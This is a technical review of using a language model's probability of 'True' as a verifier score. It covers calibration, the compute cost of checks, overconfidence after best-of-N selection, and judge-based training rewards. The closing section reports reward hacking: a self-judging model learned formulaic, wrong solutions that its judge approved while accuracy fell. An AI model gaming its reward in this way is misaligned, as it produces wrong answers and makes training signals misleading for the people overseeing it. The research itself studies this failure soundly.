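Other verifiers trained this way also lose the graded score. *Trust, But Verify*, a 2025 paper on training one model to solve and verify, converts each written score to 0 or 1 before using it to weight votes. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces the noise between checks, but doesn't correct mistakes that a verifier makes every time. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), which trains a model for competitive programming, checking each of eight candidate programs eight times instead of once raised accuracy from about 43% to 48%. Perfect selection among the candidates would have reached 54%.

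Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, designed a reward to keep the score graded. Their verifier, based on Qwen3-8B, reads two solutions to the same problem, reasons about both, and writes a rating v from 0 to 10 for each. The reward for each rating is

log(p̂) if the solution is right, log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong, where p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v

For a right solution, a rating of 10 gives a reward of −0.11, a rating of 5 gives −0.69 and a rating of 0 gives −2.30. The average reward is highest when p̂ equals the true chance of being right, so a solution with a 70% chance should get a rating of 7.5, and anything above 90% should get 10. Garg and colleagues chose this reward because squared error often pushed ratings to the extremes. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, so the extreme ratings probably result from how training proceeds rather than from where the optimum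 is.

Before training, nearly all ratings were 10, and solutions were right about half the time whatever their rating. After training, the ratings spread across the scale and followed accuracy much more closely. When Garg and colleagues added programming problems, the ratings bunched around 5, which earns the most reward on average if the verifier can't tell right from wrong, so they removed the hardest problems and allowed longer checks.

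The verifier's ratings also determined when to stop sampling. The generator wrote two answers and continued only if the verifier rated both as wrong. This method beat majority vote when few answers were allowed and roughly matched it when more were, with up to three times fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce graded confidence, though here the model wrote its confidence as a number and p(Yes) was not used.

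A verifier's token probabilities can remain informative after other kinds of training. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a generative verifier to check translations of problems into formal code, and reports an AUROC of 0.961 and a calibration error of 0.069. Extreme scores can also occur without reinforcement learning on verdicts. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a Gemma judge without verifier training typically gave the losing verdict a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. P(True) then rounds to 0 or 1, but the gap between the log-probabilities still separates answers that would otherwise tie.

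### What each check costs

A plain verdict takes one pass through the model, while a written check can take more computation than the answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) allowed each check up to twice as many tokens as a solution. At that limit, writing a solution and checking it 32 times takes as much computation as writing 65 solutions, so picking the best of 16 solutions this way takes as much as a majority vote over 1,040.

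With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, written checks needed 8 times as much computation as majority vote to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the same verifier nearly doubled majority vote's accuracy but used 256 times the computation. The fine-tuned verifier did need up to 16 times less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

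Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a given amount of computation between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as the amount of computation to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as that amount to the power 0.39. With 100 times the computation, that means about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks of each.

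Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation Heimdall uses on AIME 2025 in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Checking a solution once took about 1.5 times as much computation as writing it. A trained classifier took 2% as much as writing the solution, or about 76 times less than Heimdall, though much of that gap is due to the classifier's small size (1.5 billion parameters).

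With 32 solutions, picking the one the classifier scored highest was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority vote. Even after training, wrong answers sometimes got the top scores. Weighting the vote by the same scores raised accuracy to 68.8%. Montgomery and colleagues found that, with equal compute, combining the classifier with voting beat Heimdall until the budget slightly exceeded the compute needed to write 32 solutions.

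Heimdall did better with much larger budgets. With 256 solutions per problem and 64 checks of each solution, or 16,384 checks per problem, it solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, while majority vote levelled off at 21. Four problems had only one correct solution among the 256, and Heimdall picked it out for one of the four.

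## Does choosing the highest-scoring answer make the score overconfident?

A score can be calibrated over all of a generator's answers and still be too high for the answers that best-of-N returns. This happens without any change to the judge's weights or scores, because the selected answers are not a representative sample.

### When selection does no harm

Suppose that on every question half of the answers score 0.9 and half score 0.5, and that each answer is right with probability equal to its score, whatever the other answers score. Best-of-4 returns an answer scoring 0.9 unless all four score 0.5, which happens one time in 16. Selected answers that score 0.9 are still right 90% of the time. Selection raises accuracy from 70% to 87.5%, which matches the selected answers' average score of 0.875.

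This works because the score is calibrated within each question, and the other candidates' scores carry no further information about this one. In symbols, for every answer i,

P(answer i is right | question, s₁, …, s_N) = sᵢ

Best-of-N selects an answer using only the scores, so once they are known, learning that answer i was selected adds no information. Its chance of being right therefore stays at sᵢ. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su et al., 2026) proves more generally that selection preserves calibration if the score matches accuracy given everything the selection rule uses.

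The earlier score of 0.9 for easy questions and 0.2 for hard ones also meets the condition, so it stays calibrated for winners.

### How a calibrated score becomes overconfident

Suppose that on half the questions every answer is right and scores high. On the other half every answer is wrong, but a quarter of the answers still score high. Of 1,000 answers, 625 score high, and 500 of those are right, so a high-scoring answer has an 80% chance of being right. A calibrated judge reports 0.8 for the high-scoring answers and 0 for the rest, which are all wrong.

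Best-of-N returns a high-scoring answer to every easy question. On a hard question it does so unless all N answers score low, which has probability 0.75^N. Therefore

P(right | winner scores 0.8) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75^N)) = 1 / (2 − 0.75^N)

| N | Winners at 0.8 that are right (%) | Average score of all winners | Accuracy of all winners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.58 | 50 |
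| 4 | 59 | 0.67 | 50 |
| 8 | 53 | 0.76 | 50 |

Accuracy stays at 50% because all answers to a question are equally good. Only the reported confidence rises, so this overconfidence is a separate problem from the ceiling on best-of-N accuracy.

With N = 2, for example, a high-scoring right answer is always paired with another high-scoring answer, so it is selected half the time. A high-scoring wrong answer is usually paired with a low-scoring one, so it is selected seven times in eight. Selection therefore keeps a larger share of the high-scoring wrong answers than of the high-scoring right ones.

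Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give an identity that covers any selection rule. For a score that starts out calibrated,

accuracy of chosen answers at score s = s + Cov(right, chosen | s) / P(chosen | s)

In the example with N = 2, the covariance is −0.06 and the chance of being chosen is 0.575. Dividing the first by the second gives about −0.10, which lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.70. Scores stay calibrated after selection if and only if the covariance is zero. Somani and colleagues include taking the top k items among the rules that preserve calibration. That is right for unrelated items, but best-of-N candidates answer the same question, so one candidate's score is evidence about how hard the question is for the others.

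### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysis has a closely related problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

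When options differ in true quality, part of a high estimate is real. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate of the winner as

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N

where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from true quality, and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If V is 1 and λ is one half, the winner is overestimated by 0.73 at N = 4 and by 1.25 at N = 16.

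Calibration partly protects against the overconfidence caused by choosing the highest-scoring answer. An unbiased estimate matches the truth on average for each option, whereas a calibrated score equals the fraction of options with that score that are true, so it already discounts for its own error. This discount would be enough if the options were unrelated, but when they answer the same question, each one's estimated probability of being true should also depend on the other candidates' scores.

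Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which replaces each estimate with the expected true value given all the estimates. In the example with easy and hard questions, if all four answers score high, the chance that the winner is right is 1 / (1 + 0.25⁴), or 99.6%. If even one scores low, the question is hard and the winner is certainly wrong. Best-of-N doesn't use this information, so the winner's score is 0.8 in both cases.

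Research on reward models, which predict how much people will like a response, found a similar gap before anyone measured it for P(True). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 60,000 responses. As n grew, the small model's score for the winner kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score followed

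gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

with α and β fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. They would make the small model exaggerate gains, but a higher score would still mean a better response on average. So in these experiments, the small model was overconfident and also failed to rank the top-scoring responses correctly.

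*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and up to 8,192 responses. The best gain they could reach grew very slowly with the number of comparisons used to train the small model, roughly as the square root of that number's logarithm. Their theory implies that N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Beyond that, extra candidates help little and may do harm.

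### Measurements on selected answers

Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect on correctness scores directly. Their own judges give probabilities for lettered options, as in some versions of P(True). Among individual answers that their 9-billion-parameter judge scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 92% were right, compared with 78% of best-of-32 winners in the same range. In that range, the judge was therefore underconfident about individual answers and overconfident about selected ones.

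They then recalibrated nine judges on individual answers and applied them to the highest-scoring answers. At N = 16, the scores were too high for 111 of 113 generator-judge pairs. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with N in all 126 runs. On datasets the models had not trained on, the gap ranged from 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points.

Zhuang and colleagues also prove that accuracy at a fixed score can't rise with N if easier questions tend to produce higher scores and an answer with a given score is more likely to be right on an easier question. Their data fit this explanation. They grouped answers scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 by the average score of the other candidates, a rough measure of how easy the question was. Accuracy was 76% in the lowest group, 93% in the middle one and 98% in the highest.

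Many other confidence scores probably have the same weakness. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a classifier on internal activations that was well calibrated overall, but mostly because it separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65.

The score can also be too low if one signal is used to choose the answer and another to measure confidence. Somani and colleagues simulated this with advertising data. They calibrated a score that predicts clicks, then kept about 10% of items using a model that predicts purchases from more information. The click score was about 7 points too low when they favoured items with high purchase predictions, and about 8 points too high when they favoured items with low ones. If a system chose an answer by majority vote and reported that answer's P(True),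 I expect it would be too low, because agreement is further evidence that the answer is right.

A judge that sees all the candidates can avoid much of this overconfidence. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations for every candidate before scoring each one. The paper reports that the winner's score was well calibrated on AIME problems with 64 candidates. Accuracy also improved by up to 6% over strong baselines. The classifier is a learned version of the Bayesian adjustment, but it requires labelled training data and access to the generator's activations.

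### Which decisions need the value

Overconfidence is harmless when only the order of the scores matters. The squaring example showed that this is true of picking a winner, and *Auditing the Judge* points out that sending a fixed number of answers to a reviewer also needs only the order.

Overconfidence does matter when the system can abstain. With the earlier reward of 0.75 for abstaining, a system would release every winner scored 0.8. In the example at N = 8, these releases earn 0.53 on average, so the system would do better to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) recalibrates P(True) on 500 labelled answers and releases an answer only if the recalibrated score exceeds a threshold. Each question there has one candidate, so the calibration curve suits this use. If the system switched to best-of-16, the curve would probably give scores that are too high.

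Zhuang and colleagues set thresholds using individual answers so that at most 5% of released answers should be wrong, then applied them to the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings. When they selected from 32 answers on unfamiliar datasets, 7.6% to 10.1% of the answers released were wrong across their three judges.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, found a similar pattern on GSM8K with two 4-billion-parameter models, using scores from token probabilities or internal activations. As n increased from 1 to 32, the error rate among released answers rose from below the target to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target in three of four main cases, and did not rise in the fourth. These figures are less certain than the results from Zhuang and colleagues because they come from only the 3% to 14% of trials in which the procedure found any acceptable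 threshold.

Stopping early also depends on the score's value. Kim and colleagues stop all the parallel solutions as soon as one intermediate answer scores above a threshold. This reached the baselines' best accuracy in less than half the time. The score needn't be a true probability if people tune the threshold on labelled runs of the whole procedure, but if they set it at 0.9 to get 90% accuracy, the score must be calibrated for the answers that trigger the stop.

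The value matters most clearly when a cheap score decides which answers deserve an expensive check, such as running a large set of tests. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the cheapest way to find an answer that passes. Let h(r) be the chance that an answer with score r passes, g the cost of generating and scoring one answer, and c the cost of a check. The best policy checks an answer when h(r) exceeds a threshold τ that solves

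c × E[max(h(r) − τ, 0)] = τ × g

and its expected total cost is c/τ. Suppose g is 1, c is 4, and half the answers to a question have a 0.8 chance of passing while the other half have a 0.2 chance. Then τ is 0.53, the program checks only the better half, and the expected cost is 7.5.

If an overconfident judge scores the same answers 0.9 and 0.7, their order doesn't change. But the threshold calculated from those scores is 0.64, so the program checks every answer and the expected cost rises to 10. The function h is also specific to each question, so a score that is calibrated only on average over many questions can still give the wrong threshold.

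Dughmi and colleagues also offer a method, ADAP, that needs only the order of the scores. It draws larger and larger batches of answers and checks the highest-ranked ones in each, assuming that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum, which is a very loose guarantee. In their experiments, though, ADAP's cost was lower than that of the least costly fixed plan that always succeeded, by a factor of 2.9 on competition mathematics and 5.5 on programming problems. A system that can run some real checks may therefore not need a calibrated score.

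### Recalibrating on the winners

The most direct remedy is to fit the recalibration curve on selected answers. For each labelled question, the program draws N answers, applies the selection rule, and records the selected answer's score and whether it is right. It then fits a curve to these pairs. In the example, the curve would change a score of 0.8 to 0.59 at N = 4 and to 0.53 at N = 8, so a curve fitted at one N doesn't suit another.

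A curve based only on the winner's score corrects the average but can't separate winners that are almost certainly right from those that are certainly wrong. Zhuang and colleagues therefore also used N and the average score of all the candidates. They fitted this model at N = 1, 4 and 16. For N from 2 to 32, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.8 to 14.6 points without the model and −1.2 to 0.3 points with it. Thresholds set on winners kept the error rate within 5% in all 67 pairings.

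Somani and colleagues used the simpler kind of curve in a live advertising system. Filtering had raised the calibration error of a relevance score from about 0.02 to 0.08. Fitting a curve on the ads that passed the filter reduced the error to between 0.02 and 0.03. They had about 500,000 labelled ads for this. They advise refitting regularly because the corrected scores change which ads later stages keep.

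Few people who use P(True) have that many labels. Each question supplies only one winner, so getting 500 labelled winners at N = 16 requires generating 8,000 answers, though only the winners need labels. The labels must also come from questions similar to the ones being scored. When Zhuang and colleagues applied their fitted curves to unfamiliar datasets, the scores were still up to 6.1 points too high.

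With few labels, a system using a safe threshold may release almost no answers. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, Balaji's standard procedure needs at least 51 labelled answers above the threshold with no errors. Balaji also set thresholds on best-of-32 winners, using 74 labelled problems for one model and 122 for the other. In three of the four main cases, the system released 0.5% of its answers or fewer on average. In the fourth, it released 22%, and there selection had made the answers considerably more accurate.

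## How is a truth judgment turned into a training reward?

Best-of-N uses a score to choose among answers a model has already written. Training uses the score to change the model so that a single draw is more likely to be a high-scoring answer. Researchers have done this in three ways: training on pairs of better and worse sampled answers, using the judge's written verdict as a reward, and using the probability the judge gives to the answer being true.

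### Training on pairs of better and worse answers

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, used P(True) to make two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models state fewer falsehoods. One of their tasks was writing biographies, which usually mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text would be of little use. Their method for such texts has five steps:

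1. The model writes several texts for the same prompt.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each text into single claims and writes a question that each claim answers.
3. The model judges each claim, and the probability of "True" is the claim's score.
4. The average over a text's claims is the text's score.
5. The highest-scoring texts become the preferred ones, and each forms a pair with every other text, leaving out ties. With three preferred texts out of ten, this gives up to 21 pairs.

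As a side effect, averaging claim scores rewards leaving out doubtful claims but not adding more true ones. A biography whose three claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets 0.70, but it would get 0.85 without the third claim.

The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward during training. For each pair, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

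where y_w is the preferred text, y_l is the other one, π(y) is the probability of a text under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A larger β holds the model closer to the copy. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63.

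DPO uses only the order of the two texts' scores, so a pair with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 counts as much as one with 0.9 and 0.2. Squaring the text scores would change nothing, but squaring the claim scores before averaging them could change which text is preferred. Suppose one text has claims at 0.9 and 0.5, and another has two claims at 0.72. The averages are 0.70 and 0.72, so the second text is preferred. With squared claim scores, the averages are 0.53 and 0.52, so the first text is preferred. A judge that ranks claims perfectly can therefore still rank long texts wrongly if its scores are inaccurate.

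The LLaMA models were overconfident judges, so Zhang and colleagues first tuned the judge on answers the model had sampled for about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and a collection of reasoning tasks. A separate language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a known correct one. For a correct answer, the tuning loss is −log P(True), which is the classifier part of the generative verifier's yes/no loss.

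The table compares the starting models with versions trained on scores from the raw judge and from the tuned judge. The last column, FActScore, is roughly the percentage of facts in a biography that are correct.

| Model and judge | TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% right) | TruthfulQA, written answers (% true and informative) | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
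| LLaMA-7B, before training | 25.6 | 26.9 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, raw judge | 36.6 | 41.5 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, tuned judge | 45.5 | 45.8 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, before training | 28.9 | 39.0 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, raw judge | 43.2 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, tuned judge | 44.1 | 53.4 | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5 |

Tuning the judge greatly increased the gains from training. On biographies, training on raw P(True) raised LLaMA-7B's FActScore by 0.6 points, compared with 7.6 for the tuned judge. Training with the raw judge mostly made the biographies shorter, with fewer correct facts as well as fewer wrong ones, as one would expect from averaging over claims. On written TruthfulQA answers, LLaMA2-7B gained 2 points with the raw judge and 14 with the tuned one.

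The multiple-choice gains are harder to attribute to the truth judgments. For LLaMA2-7B, the raw judge's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.51, close to guessing, yet training on its scores raised accuracy by 14 points. Preferring the most common meaning among the sampled answers, without judging their truth, raised accuracy almost as much, to 42.5%. On written answers, that rule reached 42.3%, slightly better than raw P(True). For this model, P(True) clearly outperformed that rule only after labelled answers had improved the judge, and even then its AUROC on TruthfulQA was only 0.59.

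### The written verdict as a reward

DPO trains the model on texts that the starting model wrote, so the judge never scores anything the model writes later in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and the judge scores each one.

*Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains FLAN-T5-Large, a 780-million-parameter model, using rewards based on a frozen copy's judgments of its answers. After the model answers a question, the frozen copy of the starting model receives the question and answer and replies to "Is the answer to the question correct?" A program converts the reply into a reward of 1 or 0. For translations and summaries, the copy gives a grade from 1 to 10 instead. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update,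 then adjusts the trained model's weights, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

A written verdict carries less information than P(True). If the judge samples its reply, the reward equals P(True) only on average. If the judge always writes the more probable verdict, solutions A, B and C from the first table would all earn a reward of 1, although C is wrong.

Training raised average accuracy over 12 reasoning tasks by 5.6 points compared with the starting model's most probable answers, but the results varied a lot between tasks. On logic puzzles that involve putting seven objects in order, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 39.2%, while training on the correct answers reached 45.7%. On judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 53.5%, while training on the correct answers reached 68.8%. The small model's verdicts apparently contained almost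 none of what could be learned on that task.

### The probability as a reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used the judge's probability directly. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote six solutions to each GSM8K problem. The same model, with its current weights, then read the problem, one solution, the final answer that a program had extracted from it, and the question "Is the answer correct?" The solution's reward was

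r = log p(Yes)

The reward is the raw probability of "Yes", not divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A solution therefore also gets a slightly higher reward if it makes the judge more likely to reply in the required format.

The reward enters training through a group-relative update, a simplified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the solutions to the same problem:

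Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The update then lowers

loss = −(1/n) × Σ Aᵢ × log π(yᵢ)

where n is the number of solutions and π(yᵢ) is the probability of writing solution i. As in the earlier example, solutions above the average become more probable and those below it less probable.

The reason this works takes two lines of algebra. The average reward is J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over every possible solution y. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

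∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

which is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over solutions drawn from the model. A program can estimate this from a handful of samples, without knowing how the reward came about. Subtracting the group's average keeps the direction of the expected update and only shrinks it by a factor of (n − 1)/n, or 5/6 for six solutions. It also removes a lot of noise. Without it, if all the rewards were positive, the update would push up every solution it happened to sample.

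Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rentschler and Roberts omit this step because it weights problems differently depending on their difficulty. With graded scores, the division would also make the model learn as much from a trivial difference as from a clear one. In a group of two, solutions scored 0.51 and 0.49 would get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as solutions scored 0.9 and 0.1.

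Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90% early in training and stayed close to that of an otherwise identical run that used the true answers as its reward. Some of the rise probably came from learning the answer format, because the starting model had never learned to follow instructions and a solution counted as right only if its final answer was a whole number in a box. The evaluation prompt told the judge to reject solutions if it could not find an answer in that format, so even a mediocre judge could have taught it.

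Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out another reason for caution in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*: Qwen models can improve on mathematics even when the rewards are random. They therefore included a random reward in their own test. Their generator was Qwen3-1.7B, and their frozen judge was a 26-billion-parameter model with an extra output layer trained to choose among options. They averaged the judge's probability over both orders of "correct" and "incorrect", recalibrated it on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, and used the result, not its logarithm, as the reward. The update again subtracted the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

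With the judge's scores as the reward, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% after 100 training steps. It reached 76.9% with the answer key as the reward and about 72.9% with random rewards. This is better evidence that the judge's scores themselves contribute to the improvement. But the judge was about 15 times as large as the generator, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would improve as much from its own judgments.

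### Rewarding p or log p

Taking the logarithm of the score, like squaring it, doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks, but it does affect training. The first column shows the scores p that the judge might give four answers to the same question.

| p | log p | Advantage with p | Advantage with log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.11 | +0.35 | +1.30 |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | +0.25 | +1.18 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.05 | +0.71 |
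| 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.54 | −3.20 |

With p as the reward, training makes the third answer slightly less probable, because its score is below the average of the scores, 0.55. With log p, training makes the same answer clearly more probable, because its score is above their geometric mean, 0.24. The fourth answer's low score pulls the geometric mean far down. Without that answer, both rewards would make the third answer less probable.

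The logarithm is steep near zero, so raising a score p from 0.01 to 0.02 increases log p by as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. Training on log p therefore mainly removes answers that the judge firmly rejects and does less to distinguish among acceptable ones. The reward also has no lower limit. If a judge gives one answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, as some judges do, the reward is −23, and that answer alone determines almost the whole update for the question.

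If the goal is correctness, p seems a better reward than log p, because the average of p equals the model's accuracy when the judge is calibrated on the answers the model writes. Suppose one method of solving a problem always produces answers that score 0.6, and another produces answers that score 1.0 half the time and 0.3 the other half. With a calibrated judge, the second method is right more often, 65% of the time against 60%. Its average p is therefore higher, but its average log p is lower, at −0.60 against −0.51, so a log p reward would favour the first method.

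The logarithm makes more sense when an answer has to satisfy several conditions at once. Rentschler and Roberts add the log-probabilities for different questions, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and another scores 0.5 for both. The probabilities add up to 1.0 for each answer, but the logarithms add up to −2.41 for the first and −1.39 for the second, so the balanced answer scores higher. In one experiment, they also asked the judge whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, and gave it the actual count. Solutions became nearly half as long, with no significant loss of accuracy.

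### What the gradient changes

The loss for the group-relative update contains the advantage, which comes from the judge, and log π(yᵢ), which comes from the generator. Training differentiates only log π(yᵢ) and treats the judge's score as a fixed number. The update therefore changes how likely the model is to write a given text, without computing how to change the judge's weights to raise that text's score.

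This is the whole story for a frozen judge. With a live judge, the reward r also depends on the weights in training, and the exact gradient of the average reward has a second term:

∇J = average of r(y) ∇log π(y) + average of ∇r(y)

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAL* that the usual formula assumes the second term is zero. If r is log p(Yes), training on this term is the same as training a verifier on the yes/no loss with every answer labelled "Yes". It would teach the model to approve whatever it writes, without improving its answers. Rentschler and Roberts use an update that leaves this term out, which is clearly the right choice here.

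*REAL* keeps the second term but uses it to train the model as a judge. The reward is higher the closer the model's expected grade is to a known correct grade, so the second term moves the grade towards the correct value instead of always upwards.

Training can still change a live judge's verdicts when the second term is left out, because the same weights produce the solutions and the verdicts. An update that makes some style of solution more probable can also change how the model judges that style. Nothing in the loss controls this side effect, which could make the verdicts better or worse.

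### Frozen and live judges

A frozen judge always gives the same text the same score. Pang and colleagues chose one to keep training stable, because the rewards could otherwise shift as the model changed. But a frozen judge does not improve during training, and they leave open whether the starting model can still judge well enough once the model in training has improved. The worry is reasonable, because Kadavath and colleagues found that models are better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones.

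A live judge requires no second model in memory, and its judgments could improve as the model gets better at solving problems. But because the judge changes during training, a higher average reward may mean that the solutions have improved or that the judge has become more lenient, and the reward alone doesn't show which.

Rentschler and Roberts compared both designs, using Qwen3-4B-Base as the generator and either its current weights or its starting weights as the judge, and accuracy was about the same. They also tried frozen judges from other model families, and the choice of judge mattered less than the choice of generator. But GSM8K is an easy test for a judge, because a model that solves over 90% of the problems gives few wrong answers to catch. In much longer runs with the current weights as the judge, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising.

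A frozen judge can also be much stronger than the generator, which turns the method into a way of passing on knowledge from a large model to a small one. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) used Qwen3-8B to judge a model with only 125 million parameters. Their reward is a variant of P(True):

reward = σ((log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ), or 0 if this falls below a threshold

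With τ = 1 and no threshold, this is P(True). A larger τ moves extreme scores towards 0.5. For example, at τ = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

The small model reached 33.1% on GSM8K after training on the judge's scores for 385,000 questions without verified answers. It reached 30.5% after training on the true answers to GSM8K's 7,356 labelled questions, and 35.1% after training on both. The judge's scores may have done better than the true answers only because they covered over 50 times as many questions. That is still an advantage, since questions are much easier to collect than verified answers.

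The same approach also worked on harder problems, with a 9-billion-parameter judge scoring the answers of a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on the judge's scores for about 15,000 problems raised the Qwen3 model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 9.2% to 15.5%, compared with 10.7% after training on the true answers to 919 older AIME problems. Using both rewards gave 16.7%.

### Soft labels, reference answers and robots

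Judgment probabilities can also affect the reward indirectly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model compares two responses, labelled (A) and (B), and decides which is less harmful. The normalized probabilities of the two letters become the training targets for a preference model, which then supplies the reward. According to the paper, these probabilities should be fairly well calibrated because Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on multiple-choice answers.

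In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) also trained reward models on such soft labels, after averaging over both orders of the responses. If the label is 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the first response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a hard label of 1 and 0, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows.

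They also tried skipping the reward model. A frozen judge graded each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted average grade, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. When both versions used judges of the same size, human raters preferred the summaries from this direct method 60% of the time. One advantage of the direct method is that a general-purpose judge doesn't depend on texts written by the starting model. A reward model learns from those texts and can become outdated as training changes the writing.

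A judge's task is much easier when a correct answer is available, because it only has to decide whether two answers match. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used this kind of judging for exam questions whose answers are too varied for a simple program to check. They compared a written verdict of 0 or 1 with a soft reward based on the verdict's probability, using two judges and three training algorithms. On college questions from many subjects, the soft reward led to higher accuracy in four of the six comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and lower accuracy in the other two, by 0.1 and 1.5 points. On mathematics questions, it led to slightly lower accuracy in five of six. Su and colleagues suggest that judges are nearly certain whether two mathematical answers match, in which case the probability adds little to the verdict.

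The same kind of score can measure a robot's progress. In *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), a video-capable model is given a recording of a robot and a statement that the robot completes a certain task. The score is log p("True"), computed for longer and longer portions of the recording. On successful attempts, it tends to rise as the task nears completion. It averaged −1.68 when the stated task matched the video and −5.04 when it did not. The logarithm is useful here because the probability of completion can be tiny early on, when a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 may reflect real progress.

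Chen and colleagues used the score to weight examples when a robot learned by imitating human demonstrations. Each step's weight was

weight = min(exp(0.2 × change in log p), 2)

If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1 during a step, the weight is 1.58, and if it falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the weight is 0.63. Tests with a real robot arm covered six tasks, with ten trials of each and partial credit. The total score was 40.7 out of 60, compared with 28.7 for ordinary imitation, and every task improved. The judge's score only determines how much each existing demonstration counts, so the robot cannot find new behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly.

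## Does the reward keep tracking correctness as training goes on?

The reward stopped tracking correctness in the one study that trained on P(True) long enough to find out. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their GSM8K experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, in which the reward was log p(Yes), computed with the model's own current weights, and kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising while accuracy, which it was meant to track, fell sharply, a failure known as reward hacking.

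Solutions from late in training were formulaic and had less and less to do with the problem. Some repeated the final answer excessively, and others included claims that it was the only logical conclusion. One solution began with a wrong answer before any working, then added up a $15 restaurant order as $18 and ended with a calculation arranged to give its initial answer. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they read.

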